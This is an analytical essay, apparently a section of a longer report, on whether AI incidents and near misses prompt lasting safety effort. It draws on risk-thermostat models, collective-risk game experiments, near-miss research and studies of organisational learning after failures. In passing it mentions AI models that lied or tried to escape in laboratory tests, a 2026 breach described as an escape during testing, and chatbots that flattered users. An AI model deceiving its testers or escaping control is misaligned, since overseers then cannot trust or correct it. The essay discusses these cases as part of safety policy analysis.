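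In a minimal model, D incidents a month would occur without any safety effort, and effort prevents S of them. People tolerate T incidents a month. Effort increases while the number of remaining incidents, D − S, is above T and falls while it is below, so effort settles where S = D − T. If D is 10 and T is 2, effort settles at the level that prevents 8 incidents a month.

Suppose a charity funds work that prevents 3 of the 10 incidents. Companies face less pressure and reduce their own effort until they prevent only 5. Two incidents a month still occur, and the charity has only saved the companies money. The model therefore implies that donors should fund work that companies wouldn't do anyway and that doesn't reduce warning signs, such as research on how to verify an AI treaty.

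Effort also lags if AI becomes more dangerous over time. Suppose D rises by 1 each month, and each month companies close half the gap between the number of incidents they see and the 2 that people tolerate. The number of incidents then settles at 4, above the tolerated 2, even though companies increase their effort every month.

People can feel safer than they are because they react only to the incidents they see. If half of all incidents stay hidden, people will see only the 2 they tolerate when 4 are occurring, and effort will settle at preventing 6 instead of 8. The gap could be much larger for a danger that gives no early signs. Reacting to incidents also stops working once an AI system can seize control, because the next failure might leave nobody able to respond.

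### Whether preventing small incidents delays a larger response

If people act only when they see harm, a measure that prevents small incidents also delays the response to large ones. Whether this makes early restraint a mistake depends on what the early measure prevents.

In the earlier example, exposure doubles each period. Suppose people adopt the 90 per cent measure in the period after harm reaches 8 units. Without an early measure, harm reaches 8 units in the fourth period and the strong measure starts in the fifth. An early measure that halves harm delays both events by one period, but it still slightly reduces total harm over six periods, from 19.8 units to 18.7.

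The result is very different if the early measure prevents only the small, visible incidents and leaves a more serious danger untouched. A developer might train an AI agent to stop deleting files without making it any less likely to break into other companies' computers. If the serious danger grows with exposure and only the strong measure reduces it, preventing the visible incidents raises the total serious danger from 19.8 units to 34.2, an increase of almost three-quarters.

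Early restraint is therefore safest when it addresses the cause that small and large failures share. Developers can also make failures more visible without letting more of them happen. In the example with hidden incidents, full reporting would raise effort from 6 to 8 and cut incidents from 4 to 2. People can also learn of the danger from reports of near misses, before anyone is hurt. Deliberately allowing small incidents is much riskier, because nobody can guarantee that they will stay small.

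The idea that people adjust their behaviour to a fixed level of risk comes from research on safety in fields other than AI. The trade magazine article *Why safety can be dangerous* (ISHN) traces the phrase "risk thermostat" to the psychologist Gerald Wilde. It also describes Sam Peltzman's finding that new car safety devices reduced deaths and injuries per accident, but that more pedestrian injuries and property damage offset the gain. Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* gives the example of a driver who responds to seat belts and airbags by driving faster.

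This evidence supports the mechanism more than its application to AI. A driver who takes more risk arrives sooner and bears much of that risk, whereas an AI company mostly responds to what other people notice and demand. It is also easier to show that safety devices encourage some additional risk than to show that this risk cancels their whole benefit, as a strict thermostat model predicts.

Commercial aviation is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed tolerance for accidents. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a rate of fewer than one fatal crash per 20 million flight hours. Investigators still examine every crash exhaustively. Such a low rate would be hard to explain if airlines and regulators had relaxed each time crashes became rarer. Permanent institutions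 can apparently keep safety effort high after public fear fades, and people may come to tolerate fewer accidents as flying gets safer.

An increase in safety effort after an incident isn't enough to confirm the thermostat model, because companies would also do more if they had learned something new. Under the thermostat model, effort will fall when incidents become rare, while a company that has learned a lasting lesson should keep its safeguards. Experiments on near misses, covered in the next section, test the related question of whether people become more or less careful after a lucky escape.

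### Whether warning shots bring action

People who expect warning shots to bring action can point to three ways an incident might help. It might put AI in the news when voters and politicians are busy with other problems, show people who were privately worried that others are worried too, and give engineers a real failure to study. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable causes and changed its designs, and six of the seven spacecraft it later sent to land on the Moon did so.

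Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to halt development of the most advanced AI, use Apollo 1 to argue that AI is different. NASA's engineers understood every component and could identify the likely fault, a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line. AI developers can't yet trace bad behaviour to its cause, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. In August 2025, chatbots still flattered users excessively, months after widely reported cases in which such flattery had contributed to psychosis and suicide.

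The founder of one group that campaigns for a pause in AI development raises a different objection, that people recognise a warning only if they already understand the danger. If an AI system controlling hospital equipment caused the deaths of several thousand intensive care patients, hospitals might at first report power cuts or faulty software updates. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have stopped following the story. Anyone who wants such an event to lead to regulation therefore has to persuade people beforehand, which is slow. The campaigner also finds it callous to hope for a disaster.

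That objection does not rule out effective warning shots, and the same campaigner regards the release of ChatGPT as one because it convinced people who had already thought about what it would mean if computers could hold a conversation. Other advocates think no disaster is necessary. They point out that governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one, and expect politicians to act once they realize that AI threatens their own lives.

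The dispute is hard to settle because, as Gwern points out, a warning shot is a conclusion people draw about an incident, not something they observe. He compares AI failures with Cold War near misses, which some people cite as proof that nuclear war was close and others as proof that the safeguards worked. The claim that warning shots persuade people is also circular if only persuasive incidents count as warning shots, so for a fair test researchers have to choose the incidents before looking at the response.

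The severity of an incident does not reliably predict the response. A cyberattack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression abroad except on security specialists. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and the resulting fuel shortages and panic buying led the White House to get involved. Disruption to daily life seems to have influenced the response more than technical sophistication did.

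People must also blame AI and conclude that there should be less of it. An engineered pandemic might not lead them to either conclusion. Investigators still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and proving that a chatbot had helped someone design a virus would be even harder. Even with proof, governments might want more AI to develop vaccines. Similarly, a cyberattack could persuade companies to buy AI defences, and an army that wins with AI will probably want more of it. Another obstacle is that people get used to failures that gradually get worse.

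The Hugging Face breach partly met these standards. It was sudden, and OpenAI's acknowledgement left no doubt that AI was responsible, but few people outside the industry would have noticed any disruption.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an incident would draw attention to the danger they worry about most. They expect a *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than any human, to allow no second attempt. Any earlier disaster would come from a weaker system, and companies could blame the person who misused it or say a smarter model wouldn't have made the mistake.

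*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses Covid-19 as its main historical example. Some biosecurity experts had long worried about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly. The pandemic killed millions of people, and researchers could not rule out a laboratory accident as its cause. Yet according to the book, such research was still largely unrestricted worldwide in August 2025, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Covid-19 is a weaker example than a confirmed laboratory leak would have been, because uncertainty about its cause gave opponents of a ban a reason to resist, but the causes of AI incidents may be just as uncertain.

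The attacks of 11 September 2001 had the opposite result. The United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way if enough people in government had prepared for it. The example supports the case for preparing, but it also shows that a shock can lead to a very large response against the wrong target. A later section covers when disasters have led to treaties and lasting laws.

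Yudkowsky and Soares published their doubts almost a year before the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Gwern's remark and the campaigner's objection also came before it. The thermostat model and the suggestion that politicians will act without a disaster came after it, so the immediate reaction to the breach doesn't count as a successful prediction for either.

The earlier doubts are not easy to test either, because they allow for several outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a future warning might lead to little action, a harmful overreaction or, with preparation, a useful ban. They described the reaction to earlier signs, such as models that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests, as "a collective shrug". The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were a stronger response, but fell well short of the international halt that Yudkowsky and Soares consider necessary.

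## Experiments on early and late contributions and on near misses

Models of waiting depend on assumptions about how people react to danger. Experimenters can watch people choose and change one condition at a time to find out what makes a group act sooner. In one line of experiments, students pay to avert a loss that would hit their whole group. In another, people decide how much risk to take after hearing that a disaster nearly happened.

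### The collective-risk game

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which groups of six played a game for real money. Each player starts with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then sees what the others gave. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, they lose all of it with a probability they have known from the start.

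If everyone gives €2 a round, the group just reaches the target and each player goes home with €20. Whether that beats giving nothing depends on the probability of loss, which differed between groups:

| Probability of loss | Average payoff if nobody gives | Payoff if everyone gives €2 a round | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 50% |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 10% |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0% |

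When the risk was 10 per cent, failing made financial sense, since players earned more on average by ignoring the danger. At 90 per cent, giving nothing was a very poor financial choice, yet half of the groups still failed. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups that failed missed the target only narrowly. A group that collects €118 has paid almost as much as a successful one but is no safer than a group that paid nothing.

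The rules let a slow group catch up. Six players can give at most €24 in a round, so they could give nothing for the first five rounds and still reach €120 by giving the maximum in the last five. A euro given in the tenth round counts as much as a euro given in the first. Players also have a selfish reason to wait, because they can see whether the others are contributing before they contribute themselves.

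In this game, however, nothing bad happens until the last round is over, so the game tests whether people who postpone a precaution make up for it later, but not whether an incident would move them to do more.

### Early contributions, inequality and pledges

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, played the game with 240 students in Magdeburg, Germany, at a 50 per cent risk of loss. A computer made the first three rounds of contributions. In half of the 40 groups, it paid €2 a round for each player. In the other half, it paid €4 a round for three players and nothing for the other three. This left the first three with €28 each and the others with €40 each when they took over. In half of the groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give.

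| Groups that reached the target | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Every group had €36 in its account, which was on schedule, when its players took control of contributions. In the first round they controlled, members of groups that later succeeded gave an average of €1.92 each, and members of groups that later failed gave €1.25. This left the average failing group about €4.50 behind an even pace. Three players could have closed that gap by giving €4 instead of €2 in a single round, but the failing groups never caught up.

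In the unequal groups, success depended largely on the richer players. Over their first three free rounds, they gave €9.83 each in successful groups and €6.67 each in failing ones. The poorer players did not make up the difference, and the failing groups collected only about €93. Counting the computer's payments, the poorer members of the failing groups paid in a total of €18.17 each and the richer members €12.83.

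These figures don't prove that early giving causes success. Cooperative people probably give more in every round, so early contributions may only be a sign of a cooperative group. Some of the late shortfall was also sensible, because once the target is out of reach, a player does best to stop contributing and hope for luck. Communication may keep players contributing for longer. In another game experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, cooperative players who could share their mood and expectations coped better with a growing shortfall, although free riders took no notice.

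The computer's payments are a slightly better test, because the players did not choose them. At the same 50 per cent risk, five of ten groups succeeded in the version with equal wealth and no pledges, compared with one of ten in the 2008 experiment. The early payments had changed the incentives. With €34 left each, players could expect €17 from gambling and €20 from reaching the target, whereas in 2008 both options had been worth the same. An early contribution that everyone has to make may therefore make later ones more attractive. But the two experiments used different students and few groups, and Tavoni and colleagues note that the computer's moves may have made €2 the obvious choice.

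Pledges helped even though nobody enforced them. After the second announcement, groups promised about €30 for the last three rounds and paid almost exactly that. The increase from two successes to six in unequal groups is weak evidence, though, because a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve. Players also saw at once whether their pledges added up to the target, and after each round they saw who had paid. Voluntary promises by AI companies rarely come with either kind of information.

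Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, suggest that this kind of interaction matters most at intermediate risk, where groups in their model do better if they can contribute over several rounds and respond to one another. In the model, nobody contributes when the risk is low, and high risk favours sufficient contributions.

### An uncertain deadline

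AI developers don't know when a serious incident will come. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues built that uncertainty into the game in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (2020). They ran it with 41 groups of students in Brussels at a 90 per cent risk of loss and didn't mention climate change. Some groups knew that the game would last ten rounds. For others, a virtual die gave the game a one-in-three chance of ending after each round from the eighth onwards. In the most uncertain version, the chance was one in five after each round from the sixth onwards. The game lasted ten rounds on average in all three versions.

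A group that contributed 12 units every round, which is enough when the deadline is fixed, would miss the target in 56 per cent of games in the second version and 59 per cent in the third. To be certain of reaching the target, it would need to contribute 15 units a round in the second version and 20 in the third, close to the maximum of 24.

The more uncertain the deadline was, the earlier players gave, but this didn't help more groups reach the target. More than 65 per cent of groups reached it with a fixed deadline, about as many with moderate uncertainty, and fewer with high uncertainty. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that players hesitated to make the very large early payments needed when they couldn't be sure that others would match them.

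Late contributions made up for small early shortfalls only when players knew the deadline. When the deadline was fixed, giving fell after the fifth round and recovered in the tenth, and slightly more members of successful groups gave above their fair share in the second half than in the first. When the deadline was uncertain, successful groups gave mostly in the first half, and their members tended to give more after others had given a lot. In groups that failed under moderate uncertainty, players had a slight tendency to give more after others had given little, but this does not seem to have made up for the low contributions.

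The encouraging finding that uncertainty makes people act sooner may not carry over to AI, because the players still knew exactly how much they had to collect. Nobody can yet say how much safety work would be enough for a given AI model. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that cooperation collapses when people don't know where the dangerous threshold lies, but survives uncertainty about how bad crossing it would be.

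### Losses that can strike more than once

In the original game, a loss can occur only at the end. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues, 2018) models games in which a loss can occur in every round, or in a single round that players can't predict. All the players were simulated. They played mostly in pairs, following fixed rules for up to four rounds, and the highest-earning rules became more common in the population.

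Their payoff formula shows why timing matters. Suppose two players have €10 each and a loss takes half of what they own. If they pay in nothing, the loss is certain, and each euro they pay in lowers its probability by 5 percentage points. Each is willing to pay €4 once. On average, this leaves each player with:

| | Loss possible after both rounds | Loss possible only after the second |
|---|---|---|
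| Both pay in the first round | €2.94 | €4.20 |
| Both pay in the second round | €0.70 | €4.20 |
| Neither pays | €2.50 | €5.00 |

When losses can recur, paying €4 in the first round is worth far more than paying it later. Paying late is even worse than never paying, because the players have already lost half their money and then spend most of what remains. When the only loss comes at the end, the timing makes no difference, and in this example paying isn't worthwhile at either time because the players' combined €8 lowers the risk too little.

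In the simulations, waiting was the better strategy only if players knew when the loss would come and could remove the danger by contributing enough just beforehand. Under uncertainty or repeated losses, players did better by contributing substantially in the first round. Later contributions lowered the remaining risk but could not recover earlier losses. The paper's title overstates this result, which holds only where contributions reduce the risk.

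### How people read a near miss

Players in these games learn nothing about the danger until it strikes, whereas in real life people sometimes get a hint from a near miss. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have studied how people interpret near misses.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, first asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Participants read that the manager's decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which luck had prevented failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and both quite differently from the one whose mission had failed.

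The next studies tested whether this affects people's own choices. In one, described in Dillon and Tinsley's online supplement, everyone saw data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, although they had not necessarily concluded that failure was less likely, so repeating the statistics to them may do little good.

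A near miss can justify a little reassurance. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of failure on each mission is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent, which gives an average estimate of 20 per cent. One mission without a failure should lower her estimate to just under 19 per cent. But if the mission returned with unexpected damage to a part, her estimate should probably go up.

The same pattern appears with natural disasters, and experts seem to show it too. In experiments by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, summarized on Newswise, members of the public and professional risk experts decided how much flood insurance to buy and whether to flee a hurricane. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less insurance and were less willing to leave.

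### When a near miss serves as a warning

A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not occur led to riskier choices, while seeing it as one that almost happened encouraged precautions. Their scenarios involved hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. A reader of *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), a Schneier on Security blog post about the research, recalled that rubber seals had burned partly through on space shuttle flights before Challenger. The prevailing view was that those flights had been safe because the seals had not burned all the way.

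*Close encounters* (Dillon) distinguishes "resilient" from "vulnerable" near misses. A resilient near miss causes no visible damage and suggests that the system can cope, while a vulnerable one draws attention to the harm it almost caused and suggests that the system is fragile. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) tested the difference with a hurricane threat. People who heard of an earlier near miss without damage took fewer precautions than people who heard of one with obvious harm or of none at all. The harmless near miss had made them more optimistic in general but had not changed their willingness to take risks. Obvious harm may therefore only remove the false reassurance, without making people more careful than if they had heard nothing.

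Findings outside the laboratory are more mixed. Dillon cites a study which found that unnecessary evacuations in South Carolina for Hurricane Bertha, which missed the state in 1996, had little effect on decisions about the next storm. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* reviews research on farmers, which has produced conflicting results.

Developers have a lot of influence over how people interpret an AI failure. A company can report that it stopped an agent before the agent did any damage, or that the agent would have reached customer data if an engineer had not happened to look at the logs. Both descriptions may be true, but the experiments suggest that the second is more likely to lead to precautions.

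### Missing experiments on AI

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that tested whether reading about an AI incident changes people's support for regulation or their willingness to pay for safety. There also seems to be no version of the collective-risk game with AI models as the players.

A survey experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an account of the Hugging Face breach that stresses how little damage it did, an account that stresses how much it could have done, or a text about something else. They could then ask whether people support a licensing law and how much more they would pay each month for a chatbot that outsiders had tested. Ordinary polls from before and after the breach can't replace this experiment, because people heard plenty of other AI news in the same weeks.

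### From students to companies and states

Students in Magdeburg earned €17.23 on average for about an hour's play. The results still have value despite the small sums, because experimenters decided at random who could make pledges or who read about a near miss. This let them separate the effect of those conditions from differences between people, which is very hard to do with real companies. The near-miss results also hold for NASA staff and risk experts, so inexperience alone can't explain them.

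The size of these effects is much harder to infer for a developer deciding whether to delay a model worth billions. Companies have boards, lawyers and safety staff, and states can compel people to contribute. Such institutions can correct individual errors, for example by requiring an investigation of every near miss, but they can also make them worse. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes an analysis of two decades of unmanned flights, which found that NASA was less likely to report near misses when its emphasis on safety was weak. Dillon considers it an open question which lesson a group follows when its members have drawn opposite lessons from their near misses.

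The game also leaves out two of the main obstacles to early restraint in AI. All six players face the same loss and none competes for customers, whereas an AI company has rivals and bears only part of the harm. And €120 in the account always removes the danger, so players never have to worry about paying for the wrong thing.

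## Studies of firms, households and governments before and after failures

People in the experiments faced a danger once or twice within about an hour. Airlines, drug companies and governments face a given danger for decades, so their precautions have time to weaken while nothing goes wrong. Many of them also have enough accidents in that time for researchers to check whether they become safer afterwards.

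### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to what she called the *normalisation of deviance*. People depart from a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions they no longer see it as a departure.

The norm at NASA concerned the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Under the original design, hot gas should never have damaged them. Engineers found damage after several flights and recorded it openly. But each shuttle had come back safely, so they and their managers came to accept some erosion.

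*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching the next morning because the forecast was below freezing and the seals might fail. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had once been required to show that a flight was safe, but after a series of schedule delays the burden of proof had shifted to anyone who wanted to stop a launch.

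In this account, the managers need not have been reckless. They sincerely believed the launch was safe, because over years of successful flights they had learned to read the evidence that way. Penalties can deter managers from knowingly risking lives, but they have little effect when managers don't see the risk.

Barkett and colleagues list four conditions that let such drift continue: pressure to meet deadlines, a habit of treating past success as proof of safety, divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and overseers who grow close to those they oversee. They argue that AI companies now meet all four. The companies race each other, and they count good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Several safety researchers have resigned and complained that their employers put products first. The companies also write, apply and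 enforce their own safety policies.

Barkett and colleagues offer this as an analogy, without new data. They chose three disasters, including Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Resignations and revised safety policies would also be expected at companies that were learning under difficult conditions. Engineers can remove an O-ring and measure it, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour by an AI model is a fault. AI companies are also more aware of these dangers than NASA was, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough. They also mention the Hugging Face breach, but an escape during a test doesn't by itself establish that OpenAI's staff had grown used to earlier warnings.

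These studies suggest a way to tell drift from learning. If companies are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new findings about safety, whereas if they are drifting, the changes should follow competitors' moves and become steadily more permissive.

The proposed remedy for AI releases is to return the burden of proof to developers, who would need positive evidence of safety before each wider release. The people with the power to stop a release would not report to those under pressure to ship it. Extra rules alone would not help much, because staff who drift into unsafe practices are usually following the rules.

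### The capability trap

Precautions can also decay even when everyone knows they matter. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), by the MIT management researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, describes how this happens. A team that falls behind can work harder or improve the way it works. Working harder brings results at once, while improvement takes time away from the work and brings results later, if at all, so managers under pressure cut improvement first. The team's tools and skills then deteriorate, it falls further behind, and it has even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the *capability trap*.

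Suppose a safety team has 100 hours a week. It spends 80 on checking AI models and 20 on maintaining its tests, which is just enough to keep the tests from losing 5 per cent of their effectiveness each month. If a manager moves the 20 hours to checking, output rises from 80 units to 100. After five months it has fallen to 77, lower than before the change, and after a year it is 54. Returning to the old split at that point would cut output to 43 before any improvement could begin.

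The immediate jump makes the decision look right, and the decline comes late enough for managers to blame something else, often the staff. A team that prevents failures has little visible evidence of its work, which is what the paper's title refers to. Repenning and Sterman based their account on case studies in manufacturing, so it explains how the trap works but doesn't measure how common it is. It implies that a company that cuts back on safety work may be unable to restore it quickly after an incident, even with plenty of money.

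### Airlines, railways and coal mines

If precautions erode in quiet periods, accidents might restore them. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. It measured learning as a fall in an airline's rate of accidents and incidents, after allowing for other influences. Airlines whose earlier mishaps had varied causes later had fewer accidents than airlines whose mishaps all had similar causes.

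An airline executive gave the example of two accidents at the company. A pilot took off without having his plane de-iced, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on two engines, which lost oil in flight. A company that had only the first accident might have blamed the pilot. Because the two accidents seemed to have so little in common, the airline looked deeper and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had rushed both the pilot and the crew.

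This benefit went mainly to specialist airlines, while generalist airlines learned from the experience of others and from better technology. Improved technology also makes the industry's long-term record hard to interpret. American Airlines' accident rate fell from 24.8 per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.8 in 1981–86, but by then it was also flying much better aircraft.

In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007), Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin studied how accident costs per mile at large US freight railways between 1975 and 2001 varied with each railway's accumulated experience of operations and accidents. Railways learned mostly from their own record when their accident rate was close to the level they aimed for, and more from other railways when it was far from that level. An accident may therefore matter most when a company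 learns from it that it is doing worse than it thought.

Using data from 1983 to 2006, Peter Madsen (2009) reported in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* that US coal mining organisations learned from earlier disasters, both their own and other companies', how to prevent new ones. This is the most encouraging of the three results for late escalation because it concerns disasters rather than minor mishaps. However, inspectors also pay more attention to mines after a disaster, which may explain some of the improvement.

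### Rocket launches and the size of a failure

Madsen's next study, *Failing to Learn?*, published with Vinit Desai in 2010, compared learning from success with learning from failure. According to strategy+business' summary, *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 attempts to reach orbit by organisations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After a year, they still had 89 per cent of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34 per cent of what they had learned from a success.

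Organisations gradually lose even the lessons of failure. An organisation that keeps 89 per cent of them each year has about half left after six years and less than a third after ten. These figures come from a statistical model that estimates knowledge from later launch results, so they don't measure what engineers remember.

Madsen and Desai found that the size of a failure affects how much organisations learn from it. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, read the research on airlines, mines and launches as evidence that more severe failures give organisations a stronger push to learn. One reason may be that organisations rarely investigate small failures. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little about the foam.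 Foam struck Columbia in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes.

The damage to Atlantis contained much of the same information as the Columbia disaster, and nobody died. This is why Desai, in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), advises organisations to study near misses and small failures instead of waiting for large ones. Organisations learn more from large failures in practice, but this is a poor reason to wait, because much of the difference could come from the investigation, which an organisation can also carry out after a small failure.

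### A flaw in the standard method

Besides the usual difficulty of separating causes, these statistics may show learning where none occurred. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) found that a common test for learning detects it even in random data. The test predicts the outcome of each attempt from the numbers of earlier successes and failures.

A rocket company whose launches failed purely by chance would still appear to learn from failure. Its record would consist of runs of successes, each ending in a failure. Within each run, the failure comes when the count of successes is highest, so successes appear to make failure more likely. The count of failures then rises by one just as a new run of successes begins, so failures appear to make success more likely.

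Both counts also keep growing, which makes the usual tests of statistical significance unreliable. Such a test should give a false positive about 5 per cent of the time. In Bennett and Snyder's simulations, where every attempt had the same 1 per cent chance of failure, it gave one closer to half the time.

Bennett and Snyder then used the standard method on US liver transplants and found that hospitals appeared to learn from patients who died within a day of surgery. When they assigned the deaths at random, the apparent learning was about twice as large as in the real data. They also used a method without these flaws on more than 111,000 operations. After such a death, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 1.9 per cent instead of the usual 1.2, with a wide margin of error. Deaths further back in the previous ten operations made no clear difference.

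Bennett and Snyder's test would miss slow learning. A hospital that takes a year to retrain its surgeons would show no improvement over ten operations. They also did not rerun the airline, railway and launch studies, which they list as using similar methods. They accept that the adjustments in those studies may have reduced the problem. The results for airlines with varied accidents may be less vulnerable to it, since they depend on the kinds of accident as well as the number.

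Close observation of workplaces supports the doubts. Bennett and Snyder cite a detailed study of hospital nurses, which found that hospitals were not learning from the problems their staff met every day. They also quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many failures in their organisations deserved blame. The executives usually answered 2 to 5 per cent, but said that 70 to 90 per cent were treated as blameworthy, which gives staff a good reason not to report failures. Bennett and Snyder's paper has since won an award from the journal that published it. According to Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), the award committee thought such observation more informative than the large statistical samples, unless researchers correct the flaw.

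### Drug companies after a serious error

Accident counts can't show whether a company keeps up its safety effort, because luck affects them. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler instead followed what companies did after an error. They developed their theory from NASA, which focused on safety after losing the space shuttle Challenger but lost Columbia 17 years later. They then tested it on the companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004.

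Of these 146 companies, 48 had a serious error in those years, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). The study counted an error as serious if a company withdrew a drug for safety reasons, if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve one, or if a drug's label had to carry a new boxed warning. It measured attention to innovation by patent applications, and attention to safety by drug testing and scientific articles on new clinical trials.

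After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested more and published more about trials. The effect on safety weakened over time and companies put other activities first again, which led to further errors. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler conclude that organisations alternate between learning and forgetting. Earlier researchers had tended to ask whether or not an organisation learns.

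On this evidence late escalation is real but temporary, as the thermostat model predicts.

Polidoro's explanation is that safety competes with other goals for limited attention. He says no company in the sample managed to focus fully on safety and innovation at once. Companies prioritise safety after an error, but that priority later fades for several reasons. Experienced people leave, the company reorganises, or new executives arrive with other plans. In *Never Again… Until Next Time*, Polidoro names complacency as the most common cause, and success contributes to it. Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* adds that a company that quickly prevents a similar failure gains a false sense of security, while the press and the public lose interest.

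Liu and Triantis turned this account into a simulation. Each serious error raises a company's attention to safety towards a desired level. Between errors, attention falls by a fixed share of what remains. If it falls by 5 per cent a month, for example, 54 per cent is left after a year and 16 per cent after three. Knowledge rises and falls with attention, after a delay. In the simulation, companies that care more about safety have fewer errors and so learn less from failure. Liu and Triantis used no new data, so the simulation illustrates the theory without adding evidence for it.

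The drug company results have other possible explanations. A company that has found and fixed the fault in a drug can reasonably test less, so a decline in testing doesn't always mean the company is forgetting. The link between renewed innovation and new errors may not show carelessness either, because a company that develops twice as many drugs will have about twice as many serious errors even if it is equally careful with each. Researchers would need the number of errors per drug to establish that the company had become careless.

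Regulators may also explain part of the rise and fall. The FDA can ask for more trials after it refuses a drug, and the company's testing will drop when those trials end. Testing and publications also measure effort, so the study is better evidence that companies' priorities swing after an error than that patients are safer while safety comes first. An FDA refusal is also unlike most of the incidents in this field, because it stops a drug before it reaches the market.

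These objections weaken the claim that companies forget, but they don't show that the extra effort lasts. A useful measure of an AI developer's response to a breach would be how much monitoring and testing the developer still does two or three years later, relative to the number and capability of its models.

### Flood insurance

Households behave in much the same way, and their case is easier to interpret because the danger they face barely changes. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Justin Gallagher (2014) combined records of large regional floods in the United States with counts of flood insurance policies in each community. Flooded communities had about 9 per cent more policies in the year after a flood. The number then fell steadily and was back to its old level within about a decade.

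Communities that escaped the flood but received the same television stations also bought more insurance, though the increase was about a third as large. If 1,000 households in each community had policies before the flood, about 1,090 would have them a year later in the flooded community and 1,030 in the other. News of a disaster can evidently lead people to take precautions even when they have suffered no damage themselves.

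A river is about as likely to flood ten years after a disaster as one year after it, so the decline in insurance is hard to justify by lower risk. Gallagher found that the decline fits a model in which people learn sensibly from floods but forget older ones or never hear of them, for example because they moved in later. Insurance only pays for damage, though, and households might keep up other precautions that need no annual renewal, such as a raised boiler. A safeguard that stays in place unless someone removes it should last longer than one that has to be renewed every year.

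### What voters reward

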